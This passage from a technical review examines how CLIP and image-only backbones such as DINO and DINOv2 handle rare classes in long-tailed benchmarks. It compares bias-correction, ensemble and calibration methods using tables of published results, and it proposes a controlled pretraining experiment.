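Here $\pi_k$ is again the downstream share of class $k$. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if the two models' outputs are independent given the class, and Zhu and colleagues prove that no other combination of the two outputs does better under that assumption. The assumption can hold only roughly, since one model started as a copy of the other and the two probably share many mistakes.

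Suppose a frequent class A has 1,000 downstream images, a rare class B has 10, and A is estimated to be five times as common as B in the pretraining data. For some image, the fine-tuned model scores A ahead of B by 4.0 and the zero-shot model by 1.2. The downstream correction is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ and the pretraining correction is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. With only the downstream correction, A leads by $4.0 + 1.2 - 4.6 = 0.6$. Subtracting the pretraining correction as well puts B ahead by 1.0.

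Chen and colleagues tested this combination and its parts on CLIP. They also tried adding both corrections to the training loss, so that a single model would learn to allow for both tails. The last two columns show accuracy for the third of classes with the highest estimated pretraining frequency and the third with the lowest.

| Benchmark | Method | Many | Few | Frequent in pretraining | Rare in pretraining |
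|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | Zero-shot, corrected for pretraining | 70.2 | 68.9 | 83.6 | 53.8 |
| ImageNet-LT | Fine-tuned, corrected for downstream | 79.7 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 65.3 |
| ImageNet-LT | Both models added (GLA) | 79.8 | 74.1 | 88.3 | 65.3 |
| ImageNet-LT | Both corrections in the training loss | 80.2 | 72.0 | 88.1 | 65.3 |
| Places-LT | Zero-shot, corrected for pretraining | 40.6 | 46.6 | 61.3 | 22.6 |
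| Places-LT | Fine-tuned, corrected for downstream | 50.4 | 52.2 | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Places-LT | Both models added (GLA) | 51.2 | 53.3 | 69.1 | 35.9 |
| Places-LT | Both corrections in the training loss | 51.4 | 50.9 | 67.7 | 37.2 |

On the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT, adding the two models gives 74.1% accuracy, against 72.0% when the corrections are part of training. Most of that difference is unrelated to pretraining bias, because the fine-tuned model alone reaches 73.3% with an ordinary downstream correction after training.

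The last column is more damaging, because subtracting the estimated pretraining frequencies should help the classes that were rare in pretraining. In the combined model, those classes gain nothing on ImageNet-LT and lose 1.3 points on Places-LT, compared with the fine-tuned model alone. After the correction, the zero-shot model still does worse on them than on the classes that were frequent in pretraining, by 30 points on ImageNet-LT and 39 on Places-LT. Most of what holds the rare classes back is therefore not a bias that subtracting a fixed amount per class can remove.

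Zhu and colleagues had found larger gains with a CLIP ResNet-50. On the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT, their method reached 63.4%, compared with 56.9% for full fine-tuning with logit adjustment and 61.1% for WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models without correcting for pretraining bias. On Places-LT the scores, in the same order, were 45.3%, 34.0% and 43.9%. Most of the improvement over fine-tuning alone therefore comes from combining the fine-tuned model with the zero-shot one, and the correction may account for the remaining one or two points.

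### Rebalancing changes the classifier more than the features

The correction fails when it is part of the training loss because a trainable classifier can learn to cancel any fixed offset added to its scores. Chen and colleagues also retrain the classifier afterwards. The pretraining term could therefore help only by improving the image features.

They tested the features with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a test image the class of the most similar labelled images and so needs no trained weights of its own. The labelled images came from balanced validation sets. On the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT, accuracy was 66.1% with features trained by plain cross-entropy, 66.4% with logit adjustment and 66.3% with both corrections. On Places-LT, the corresponding figures were 47.9%, 48.8% and 48.7%. In one of Shi and colleagues' ablations, switching from cross-entropy to logit adjustment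 had raised the trained classifier's few-shot accuracy by 28 points.

In another run, Chen and colleagues trained the backbone's adapters with plain cross-entropy and used logit adjustment only for the classifier. Few-shot accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 70.4%, compared with 71.5% when they used logit adjustment throughout. So rebalancing acts mainly on the classifier and does little to improve weak features.

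### Fine-tuning removes most of the difference between models

Light fine-tuning with logit adjustment shrinks the average gap between CLIP and OpenCLIP on individual Places classes from 10.4 points to 3.5, and it shrinks the gaps between the other pairs of models to about the same level. This suggests that pretraining bias does not dominate after fine-tuning, since models with different biases should otherwise stay different.

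Some of the remaining 3.5 points must be noise, because each class has only 100 test images. If two equally good models disagreed at random on 15% of the images, with one right and the other wrong, their accuracies on a class would differ by about 3 points on average. Chen and colleagues don't report the average per-class difference between two training runs of the same model. That figure would show how much of the difference to attribute to pretraining.

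The results also include a fine-tuned OpenCLIP, which could test whether CLIP does well on the rare Places classes because its pretraining data already contained those scenes. In these models, learned vectors are added to the input of every transformer block.

| Few-shot classes of Places-LT | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 45.5 | 49.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 40.3 | 50.7 |
| MetaCLIP | 40.4 | 49.9 |

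OpenCLIP starts five points behind CLIP but finishes 1.6 points ahead, so CLIP's initial lead on these scenes can't be what keeps it ahead of ImageNet-21K pretraining. The advantage more likely comes from something the three models share, such as broad web data or a text encoder that supplies the starting classifier. With adapters on ImageNet-LT, the three also score similarly on the few-shot classes, at 71.5%, 71.7% and 72.6%.

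Another experiment by Chen and colleagues also suggests that downstream imbalance matters more than pretraining bias. They subsampled the full Places dataset so that the classes with few downstream images were also those with low estimated pretraining frequency, then repeated this with the order reversed. Average accuracy was 50.8% when the two tails coincided and 51.2% when they were opposed, compared with 53.6% for a balanced training set. If pretraining bias mattered more, aligning the tails should have lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points.

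### Frequency, difficulty or a bad name

All of this depends on what the estimated frequencies measure. Zhu and colleagues checked their method on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes whose proportions they had set themselves, and the estimates came close to the true values. But each class's training and test images came from the same collection. CLIP's pretraining images of a class can look quite different from the downstream ones, in which case the method estimates a bias specific to the downstream images.

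Zhu and colleagues make this point themselves, using eight animal classes and an OpenCLIP model as an example. The model's zero-shot accuracy on sketches was 92.3%. Correcting for the bias estimated from sketches raised this to 93.0%, while correcting for the bias estimated from a sample of the pretraining data lowered it to 89.5%. They consider the estimate from the task's own data more useful for a downstream task, which is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how often each class appeared in CLIP's pretraining data.

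CLIP may instead do poorly on some classes because they are harder to recognize. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), a standard network trained on balanced CIFAR-10 gets 91.4% on automobiles and 62.5% on cats. To test this explanation, Chen and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet-LT and sorted its per-class accuracy by each class's estimated frequency in CLIP's pretraining data. They found no downward trend, so the classes CLIP does poorly on are apparently not hard for every model.

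This check is useful but rough, because the ResNet's accuracy depends heavily on whether a class had 5 training images or 1,280, which could hide a moderate effect of difficulty. A network trained on the full, nearly balanced ImageNet would be a cleaner test. Zhu and colleagues come close to this with CLIP itself. Zero-shot CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 78.0% on the third of ImageNet classes with the highest estimated frequency and 57.2% on the lowest third. After full fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, the scores were 83.6% and 77.3%. Training on over a thousand labelled images per class cut the gap from 20.8 points to 6.3, so most of it can't come from images that are impossible to classify. The remaining gap could come from difficulty or leftover bias.

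Other explanations are specific to CLIP but have nothing to do with frequency. For example, a poor text vector would make CLIP predict a class too infrequently, and the method would record that class as rare. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP assigned over 3,500 ImageNet training images to one class that has only about a third as many. The ten classes CLIP predicted least often had image features unusually close to those of other classes, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of the skew to this confusion between classes. But they also assumed that CLIP's training data was roughly balanced. It wasn't, so they had less reason than they thought to dismiss frequency. *Unsupervised Long-Tailed Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that zero-shot CLIP favoured one class over the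 other in similar pairs such as "beach" and "sea ice", and that fine-tuning on unlabelled images made this worse.

The estimates are essentially based on how often a model predicts each class. The best evidence against reading them as frequencies comes from publicly available CLIP models, whose pretraining data researchers can count. Wen and colleagues found almost no relation between how often these models predict an ImageNet class and how often the class appears in their pretraining captions. They suspect that predictions vary because some classes are harder than others. Frequency does show clearly in the text features, where they found that common classes lie closer together than rare ones.

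Frequency still matters. Udandarao and colleagues found that zero-shot accuracy rises with concept frequency even when they count only captions or only images. But if CLIP saw few examples of a class, its accuracy on that class can be low even if it doesn't predict the class too rarely, and the estimate detects only under-prediction. The estimated frequencies are therefore a good guide to which classes zero-shot CLIP under-predicts, but they may not reliably show which classes were rare in its pretraining data. Comparing OpenCLIP's estimates with class counts from LAION would show how closely the two match, but Chen and colleagues don't report that comparison.

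### Averaging three models

Since adjusting scores during training doesn't help, Chen and colleagues propose combining models with different biases. They noticed that, in one image, fine-tuned OpenCLIP attended mostly to a dog's head while MetaCLIP attended to its body. In causal inference terms, they describe such partial cues as a confounder that links images to labels unreliably. Their remedy, which they call a backdoor adjustment, is to fine-tune CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP separately with the logit-adjusted loss and average the outputs with equal weight.

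| Benchmark | Method | All | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | LIFT | 77.0 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 71.5 |
| ImageNet-LT | Three models | 79.6 | 82.2 | 78.8 | 75.0 |
| Places-LT | LIFT | 51.5 | 51.3 | 52.2 | 50.5 |
| Places-LT | Three models | 53.0 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | LIFT | 79.1 | 72.4 | 79.0 | 81.1 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | Three models | 82.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 82.4 |

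The gains are real and require three times the computation. However, averaging several networks usually raises accuracy even when they share the same biases, and the paper has no control with three separately trained copies of CLIP. On Places-LT, the classes rare in pretraining gain between 1.3 and 1.5 points over a single model with logit adjustment, about the same as the overall gain of 1.5, as one would expect from an ordinary ensemble.

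### Adding a class hierarchy

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HGLTR*, also start from the claim that CLIP's pretraining bias is the fundamental cause of its trouble with rare classes. To address it, they draw on a tree of categories, a source of knowledge that doesn't depend on image counts. They use WordNet for ImageNet, the dataset's own two-level grouping of scenes for Places, and the biological taxonomy from kingdom to species for iNaturalist.

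The distance $H_{jk}$ between two classes is the height of their lowest shared ancestor in the tree, so two honeybee species are close and a bee and a lizard are far apart. HGLTR turns distances into similarities:

$$S_{jk} = \frac{\exp(-\tau H_{jk})}{\sum_{l}\exp(-\tau H_{jl})} .$$

It then fine-tunes CLIP with adapters and the logit-adjusted loss, plus two terms. One pulls the similarities between an image and the class texts towards the corresponding row of $S$, and the other does the same for the classifier's predictions. Both apply only to images from classes outside the tail, on the theory that tail classes have too few images to learn from and will benefit indirectly.

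| Benchmark | All | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 77.4 | 80.4 | 76.5 | 72.1 |
| Places-LT | 51.4 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 51.2 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 76.8 | 70.6 | 76.4 | 78.8 |

Zheng and colleagues present these as the best results among comparable methods, but their main comparisons leave out LIFT. On few-shot classes, HGLTR scores 0.6 points higher than the 2024 LIFT results on ImageNet-LT and 0.7 higher on Places-LT, but 2.3 lower on iNaturalist, which has the most detailed hierarchy of the three. They also never measure pretraining bias, so even a larger gain wouldn't show that the hierarchy had reduced it, because knowing which classes are related may improve accuracy without reducing bias.

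### Does ImageNet-21K have the same problem?

CLIP's bias puts it at a disadvantage to an ImageNet-21K backbone only if that backbone is less biased. ImageNet-21K's classes also vary in size, but nobody appears to have repeated the nine-group analysis for a backbone trained on it. The estimation method doesn't carry over directly, because it needs zero-shot scores for the downstream classes, which a backbone without a text encoder can't produce. But ImageNet-21K's images are labeled, so for downstream classes that also occur in it, one could count the images instead of estimating.

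The nearest evidence is a smaller experiment in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?* (2022), which compares ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet-LT with ResNet-50s pretrained on an equally large, balanced subset of ImageNet. Each network then got a new linear classifier trained on the balanced images. Supervised pretraining on ImageNet-LT gave lower accuracy on the rare classes and higher accuracy on the common ones. Uneven labels can therefore leave a bias in the features that training the classifier on balanced data doesn't remove, and an ImageNet-21K backbone may well bring such a bias to Places-LT and iNaturalist.

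## Whether models without captions do as well

Models that learn from images alone, with no captions or labels, allow a cleaner comparison with CLIP than ImageNet backbones do, because researchers can train them on the same images as a CLIP model. The two should do equally well on rare classes if broad data is enough, but CLIP should do better if captions matter.

### The same ten million images

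*Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million web images, using ViT-B/16, the same optimiser and learning rate, and 20 passes over the data for both. CLIP was also trained on the captions, while DINO learned to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. The paper tested the features by freezing each network and training a linear classifier on several labelled datasets. The table also includes the published versions of both models.

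| Model | Pretraining images | ImageNet | Cars | Birds | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, controlled | 10 million | 65.8 | 74.7 | 52.3 | 78.7 |
| DINO, controlled | 10 million | 66.4 | 54.1 | 43.0 | 80.7 |
| CLIP, published | 400 million | 79.5 | 80.8 | 74.9 | 89.7 |
| DINO, published | 1.28 million (ImageNet-1K) | 76.1 | 61.2 | 71.0 | 83.2 |

When trained on the same images, CLIP and DINO, which uses no captions, do equally well on ImageNet, but CLIP is 20.6 points ahead on cars and 9.3 on birds. Liu and colleagues conclude that language helps with fine-grained recognition, though DINO is 2 points ahead on flowers, which are also fine-grained. Captions may help most where they often name the exact type. People who post a picture of a car tend to give its make and model, while DINO's training does little to separate two similar saloons. Where the two models grouped images differently,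 CLIP tended to group them by kind of object and DINO by colour and style.

The choice of training images can matter more than the captions. The published DINO was trained on an eighth as many images as the DINO in the controlled comparison, yet it scores 28 points higher on birds. Its training was longer (384 million image views against 200 million), but ImageNet-1K's bird classes probably explain much of the difference. On cars, the published DINO scores only 7 points higher, much less than the gain from captions.

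### Captions against labels

An earlier study reached a similar conclusion about a different CLIP advantage. CLIP loses less accuracy than ImageNet models when the test images change, for example from photographs to sketches. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, measured this as

$$R(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big),$$

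where $\beta$ gives the accuracy on the changed images that one would expect from an ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy. They created ImageNet-Captions, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used, and trained a ResNet-50 on its images with either captions or class labels. Captions gave no extra robustness. Training on a more varied set of images did, and Fang and colleagues concluded that language helps mainly by making such a set easier to assemble.

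On this small dataset, training on the photographers' own captions also gave lower ImageNet accuracy than training on labels. Accuracy was 31.5% with those captions, 48.7% with labels, and 50.5% with template captions built from the class names. So if captions help CLIP, it isn't because a single caption is more informative about a class than a single label.

Another of their experiments comes close to a long-tailed test. They pretrained a ViT-B/16 on the YFCC-15M images with SimCLR, an image-only method, then fine-tuned it with plain cross-entropy on the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The most common class had 280,351 images and the rarest had one. The model reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions.

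Even that small gap may have little to do with image features. The labelled set covered only 953 of the 1,000 classes, so the classifier had no examples of the other 47. If CLIP's text encoder made it as accurate on those classes as on average, they would contribute

$$\frac{47}{1000}\times 37.9 \approx 1.8$$

of the 2.2 points. However, the published scores aren't broken down by class frequency, so we can't tell how either model did on classes with a handful of images.

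### Image-only training at web scale

Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, repeated the comparison with 2 billion images from MetaCLIP's data. They trained CLIP models and image-only models, both with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The image-only models used the method of DINOv2, Meta's successor to DINO. For their main test, they attached each model to a language model and asked it questions about pictures.

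| Parameters | CLIP | Image-only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 52.3 | 49.0 |
| 3 billion | 53.2 | 51.7 |
| 5 billion | 52.5 | 52.8 |
| 7 billion | 53.0 | 53.9 |

The image-only models kept improving with size and overtook CLIP at 5 billion parameters. After longer training, the largest one reached 86.5% on ImageNet with a linear classifier, against 86.4% for the largest published MetaCLIP model. Captions therefore aren't necessary for strong general features, at least in very large models.

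Most of the long-tailed results use ViT-B/16, which is far smaller than the models Fan and colleagues tested. CLIP was ahead at the smallest size they tried, but mostly because it did better on questions about charts and text in images, which have little to do with recognising a rare scene. On questions that depend mainly on visual detail, the image-only model was already ahead at 2 billion parameters, scoring 56.4 to CLIP's 55.0.

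None of these studies measures accuracy on rare classes after fine-tuning on a long-tailed benchmark.

### What DINOv2 learned from

DINOv2 is the obvious image-only model to test on the long-tailed benchmarks, but its training data was chosen partly to resemble existing datasets. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) searched 1.2 billion web images for pictures similar to those in curated collections, after removing near-duplicates of their own benchmarks' test images from the web pool.

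Most of the result comes from ImageNet or resembles it. According to the list of sources that Fan and colleagues reproduce, DINOv2's 142.1 million training images include:

- 14.2 million from ImageNet-22k, the collection that other papers call ImageNet-21K
- 56.8 million web images retrieved for their similarity to those, four for each original
- 41.0 million web images retrieved for their similarity to ImageNet-1K training images, 32 for each original

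Together, these make up 79% of the data. At 32 images for each original, the search would have retrieved over 22,000 web images even for the smallest ImageNet-1K class, though some would be duplicates or show something else. Rangwani's objection that CLIP's training data already included the rare classes therefore applies to DINOv2 on ImageNet-LT too.

Places, iNaturalist and CIFAR are better tests because they aren't among the sources of DINOv2's data, but they are still imperfect. One of the sources, ImageNet-22k, shares classes with CIFAR-100. The data also includes a million web images chosen to resemble SUN397, which is a collection of scenes like Places.

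### Strong on species, weaker on scenes

Oquab and colleagues compared DINOv2 with a large OpenCLIP model by training linear classifiers on frozen features.

| Model | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | Places205 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 86.2 | 73.0 | 69.8 | 91.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 86.3 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 93.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 84.5 | 76.4 | 66.2 | 91.3 |

iNaturalist is roughly a long-tailed test, because the classifier trains on imbalanced data and the validation set is balanced. DINOv2 is ahead on it by 7.4 points with ViT-L/14 and by 3.4 with the much smaller ViT-B/14. DINOv2 was pretrained without captions or labels, so its lead can't come from either.

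Like the ImageNet-21K backbone in *LIFT+*, DINOv2 beats CLIP on iNaturalist and loses to it on Places-LT. The ImageNet-21K backbone learned from labels and DINOv2 from images alone, but most of the data for both came from ImageNet or resembled it. This is good evidence that the pretraining images determine which benchmarks CLIP wins, although the models in this table also differ in size. *DINOv3* (2025) also does better on species, scoring 89.8% on iNaturalist 2021 against 87.0% for the best caption-trained model in its comparison.

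With the right training images, a model can do about as well without captions even on cars. *DINOv3* reports linear tests on the same car dataset that Liu, Zhang and colleagues used. The largest DINOv2 model, which was trained without captions, scores 94.6%, and a caption-trained EVA-CLIP with 18 billion parameters scores 95.4%. DINOv2's training data included a million web images chosen to resemble the car dataset.

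But a linear classifier trained on many labelled images can hide a weakness that would matter if there were only five. *IsoCLIP* (2026) tests image retrieval, which ranks pictures by similarity without training a classifier. DINOv2 ViT-B/14 beats a CLIP-style model of similar size on birds, 67.0 to 53.0, but scores only 22.3 on cars, against 62.3 for the CLIP-style model. Yet a linear classifier on the same DINOv2 model gets 88.2% of cars right after training on about 8,000 labelled images.

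DINOv2's features evidently contain enough information to tell cars apart, but the similarity between images depends mostly on other properties. A classifier with 40 examples of each car can learn which features to use, but one with five may not. So captions could help few-shot classes in a way ordinary linear tests miss, especially where captions tend to name the exact type. This is an inference, because none of these studies repeated the linear test with five images per class.

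*TALON* (2026) also finds CLIP about 17 points ahead of DINO on both cars and food when the task is to discover new categories in unlabelled images. But its DINO backbone was trained only on ImageNet, so the result doesn't show whether CLIP's lead comes from the captions or from the images it trained on.

### DINOv2 on the long-tailed benchmarks

Ma, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP and DINOv2 on long-tailed data in *Calibrating Biased Distribution in VFM-derived Latent Space via Cross-Domain Geometric Consistency*. They froze both backbones and trained a one-layer classifier on each, without using CLIP's text encoder. They did this both with no correction for imbalance and with a method they call calibration.

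Calibration samples rare classes more often and adds random variation to their features. For each rare class, it finds the most similar class with plenty of images and calculates the main directions $\xi_k$ in which that class's features vary, along with the variance $\lambda_k$ in each direction. It then changes a rare-class feature $z$ to

$$z' = z + \sum_k \epsilon_k\,\lambda_k\,\xi_k ,$$

where each $\epsilon_k$ is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The classifier therefore sees a wider range of plausible examples than the few real images provide. For CIFAR-100-LT and Places-LT, the similar classes come from ImageNet-1K.

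| Benchmark | Training | Backbone | All | Many | Medium | Few |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT (ratio 100) | Plain | CLIP | 49.6 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100-LT (ratio 100) | Plain | DINOv2 | 76.2 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100-LT (ratio 100) | Calibrated | CLIP | 78.9 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100-LT (ratio 100) | Calibrated | DINOv2 | 83.5 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet-LT | Plain | CLIP | 64.6 | 84.5 | 56.8 | 35.7 |
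| ImageNet-LT | Plain | DINOv2 | 70.3 | 80.2 | 68.4 | 52.6 |
| ImageNet-LT | Calibrated | CLIP | 73.5 | 80.6 | 71.9 | 60.4 |
| ImageNet-LT | Calibrated | DINOv2 | 76.5 | 80.3 | 75.2 | 69.1 |
| Places-LT | Plain | CLIP | 36.5 | 51.4 | 31.6 | 21.3 |
| Places-LT | Plain | DINOv2 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 41.0 | 33.4 |
| Places-LT | Calibrated | CLIP | 42.1 | 42.9 | 40.6 | 44.5 |
| Places-LT | Calibrated | DINOv2 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 43.8 | 42.5 |

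With plain training, DINOv2 beats CLIP by 26.6 points on CIFAR-100-LT, but most of that gap probably comes from how the classifier was trained rather than from CLIP's use of captions. CLIP's 49.6% after training is lower than its zero-shot accuracy, which the paper gives as 52.2% in one place and 64.9% in another, so the training made CLIP worse. On the full, balanced CIFAR-100, models trained with and without captions have similar accuracy. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists 91.0% for a DINOv2 ViT-L, compared with 93.0% for EVA-CLIP and 87.4% for SigLIP, which are both caption-trained.

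One possible cause is the length of the feature vectors. Ma and colleagues used the same learning rate for both backbones, but that doesn't guarantee equally fast learning. If a linear classifier takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ on an image with features $\phi$, the score of the correct class on that image rises by

$$\eta\,(1-p_y)\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2 ,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier already gives that class. If one backbone's features are ten times as long, each step has 100 times the effect. The paper doesn't say whether the features were rescaled, or which loss the classifiers used. CLIP's plain classifier may simply have trained too little to learn the rare classes.

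The calibrated results are a fairer comparison. DINOv2's lead on CIFAR-100-LT shrinks to 4.6 points, and its overlap with the benchmark's classes could explain some of that lead. DINOv2 also leads by 8.7 points on the few-shot classes of ImageNet-LT, but most of its pretraining data was from or similar to ImageNet.

On Places-LT, where DINOv2 has the least obvious head start, calibrated CLIP beats it by 2.0 points on the few-shot classes but trails it by 2.3 on the many-shot ones. The few-shot lead is close to the 1.3 points by which CLIP still led ImageNet-21K when both backbones started from class means. So without its text encoder, CLIP leads either alternative by only one or two points on the rare Places classes.

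Both calibrated models score well below the 51.6% that fine-tuned CLIP reaches on these classes with a text-based initialization. DINOv2 might also improve with fine-tuning, so the difference doesn't measure what captions add.

The backbones in this comparison also differ in how they were trained. Oquab and colleagues trained the smaller DINOv2 models to imitate their largest one, which has 1.1 billion parameters, while OpenAI trained CLIP ViT-B/16 directly. Ma and colleagues call their DINOv2 network ViT-B/16, which would mean 16-pixel patches, but the released DINOv2 models use 14-pixel patches.

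DINOv2's advantage may also depend on the kind of image. *Three LiDARs, Twenty-Five Datasets* (2026) tests tree-species recognition from laser scans rendered as pictures, using a training objective designed for long-tailed data. DINOv2 reached 81.9% overall, about the same as DenseNet-201, an older convolutional network. The study didn't test CLIP, but CLIP had similar trouble with chest X-rays. Broad pretraining on photographs may add little when the new images look nothing like them.

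### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An experiment could settle the question by using the same images and architecture, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues did, to pretrain CLIP with captions and DINO without them. It would also have to control how often the models see the classes that later become rare.

Suppose researchers choose scene classes from Places and divide them at random into groups A and B. They pretrain one pair of models on data with only ten images of each class in group A, and another pair on data with only ten images of each class in group B. They replace the removed images with unrelated ones to keep the total the same. Each class is then well covered for one pair and rare for the other, so differences in difficulty between classes cancel out. Keeping ten images instead of none also tests whether contrastive training works better on classes that are rare in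 pretraining.

Two more CLIP models would train on all the images, but with the names of one group's classes removed from the captions. Their results would show whether CLIP needs to train on images of a class or on captions that name it.

All the models then get the same fine-tuning on long-tailed data, with adapters, the logit-adjusted loss and class-mean initialisation. The classifier should use cosine similarity so that feature length doesn't matter, and each backbone needs its own learning-rate search. CLIP gets a second run with text-based initialisation, and every model also gets a run with full fine-tuning.

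The explanations predict different results on the few-shot classes:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| CLIP had already seen the rare classes | Removing images hurts CLIP and DINO about equally. With equal coverage and class-mean starts, they score about the same. |
| Caption-based training copes better with imbalance | CLIP leads even with class-mean starts, and removing images hurts it less than DINO. |
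| The text encoder supplies a better classifier | CLIP leads only with a text start, and loses most of that lead for classes whose names were removed. |
| Light fine-tuning preserves what CLIP learned | CLIP leads with adapters, but full fine-tuning hurts it more than DINO and removes most of the lead. |

More than one of these could be true. If $A$ is few-shot accuracy, the difference in how much each model depends on coverage is

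$$\big(A_{\text{CLIP, covered}} - A_{\text{CLIP, cut}}\big) - \big(A_{\text{DINO, covered}} - A_{\text{DINO, cut}}\big).$$

A value near zero would favour the coverage explanation, and a clearly negative one would favour caption-based training.

The experiment would need more test images than the Places-LT tail provides. Half of its 71 few-shot classes together have about 3,550 test images, so the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. That is close to the size of the one- or two-point backbone effects found so far. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so the researchers could build several long-tailed training sets from Places, each with different classes in the tail, and average the results.

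The design needs six pretraining runs, four for CLIP and two for DINO. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained for three days on four A100 GPUs. If each run took that long, all six would take 18 days on the same hardware. Two more runs could train ordinary classifiers on labels taken from class names in the captions, as Fang and colleagues did. Captions could then be compared with labels as well as with images alone.

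The same design would work for species. A specialised model such as BioCLIP 2, which was trained on pictures of organisms and their taxonomic names, differs from general CLIP in both its training images and its text, so a higher score wouldn't show which one helped.

Ten million images may be too few to settle the question for CLIP itself, which was trained on 400 million. Fan and colleagues found that the ranking of CLIP and image-only models reversed as the models got larger, so the experiment would be more convincing if it produced the same result at two or three model sizes.
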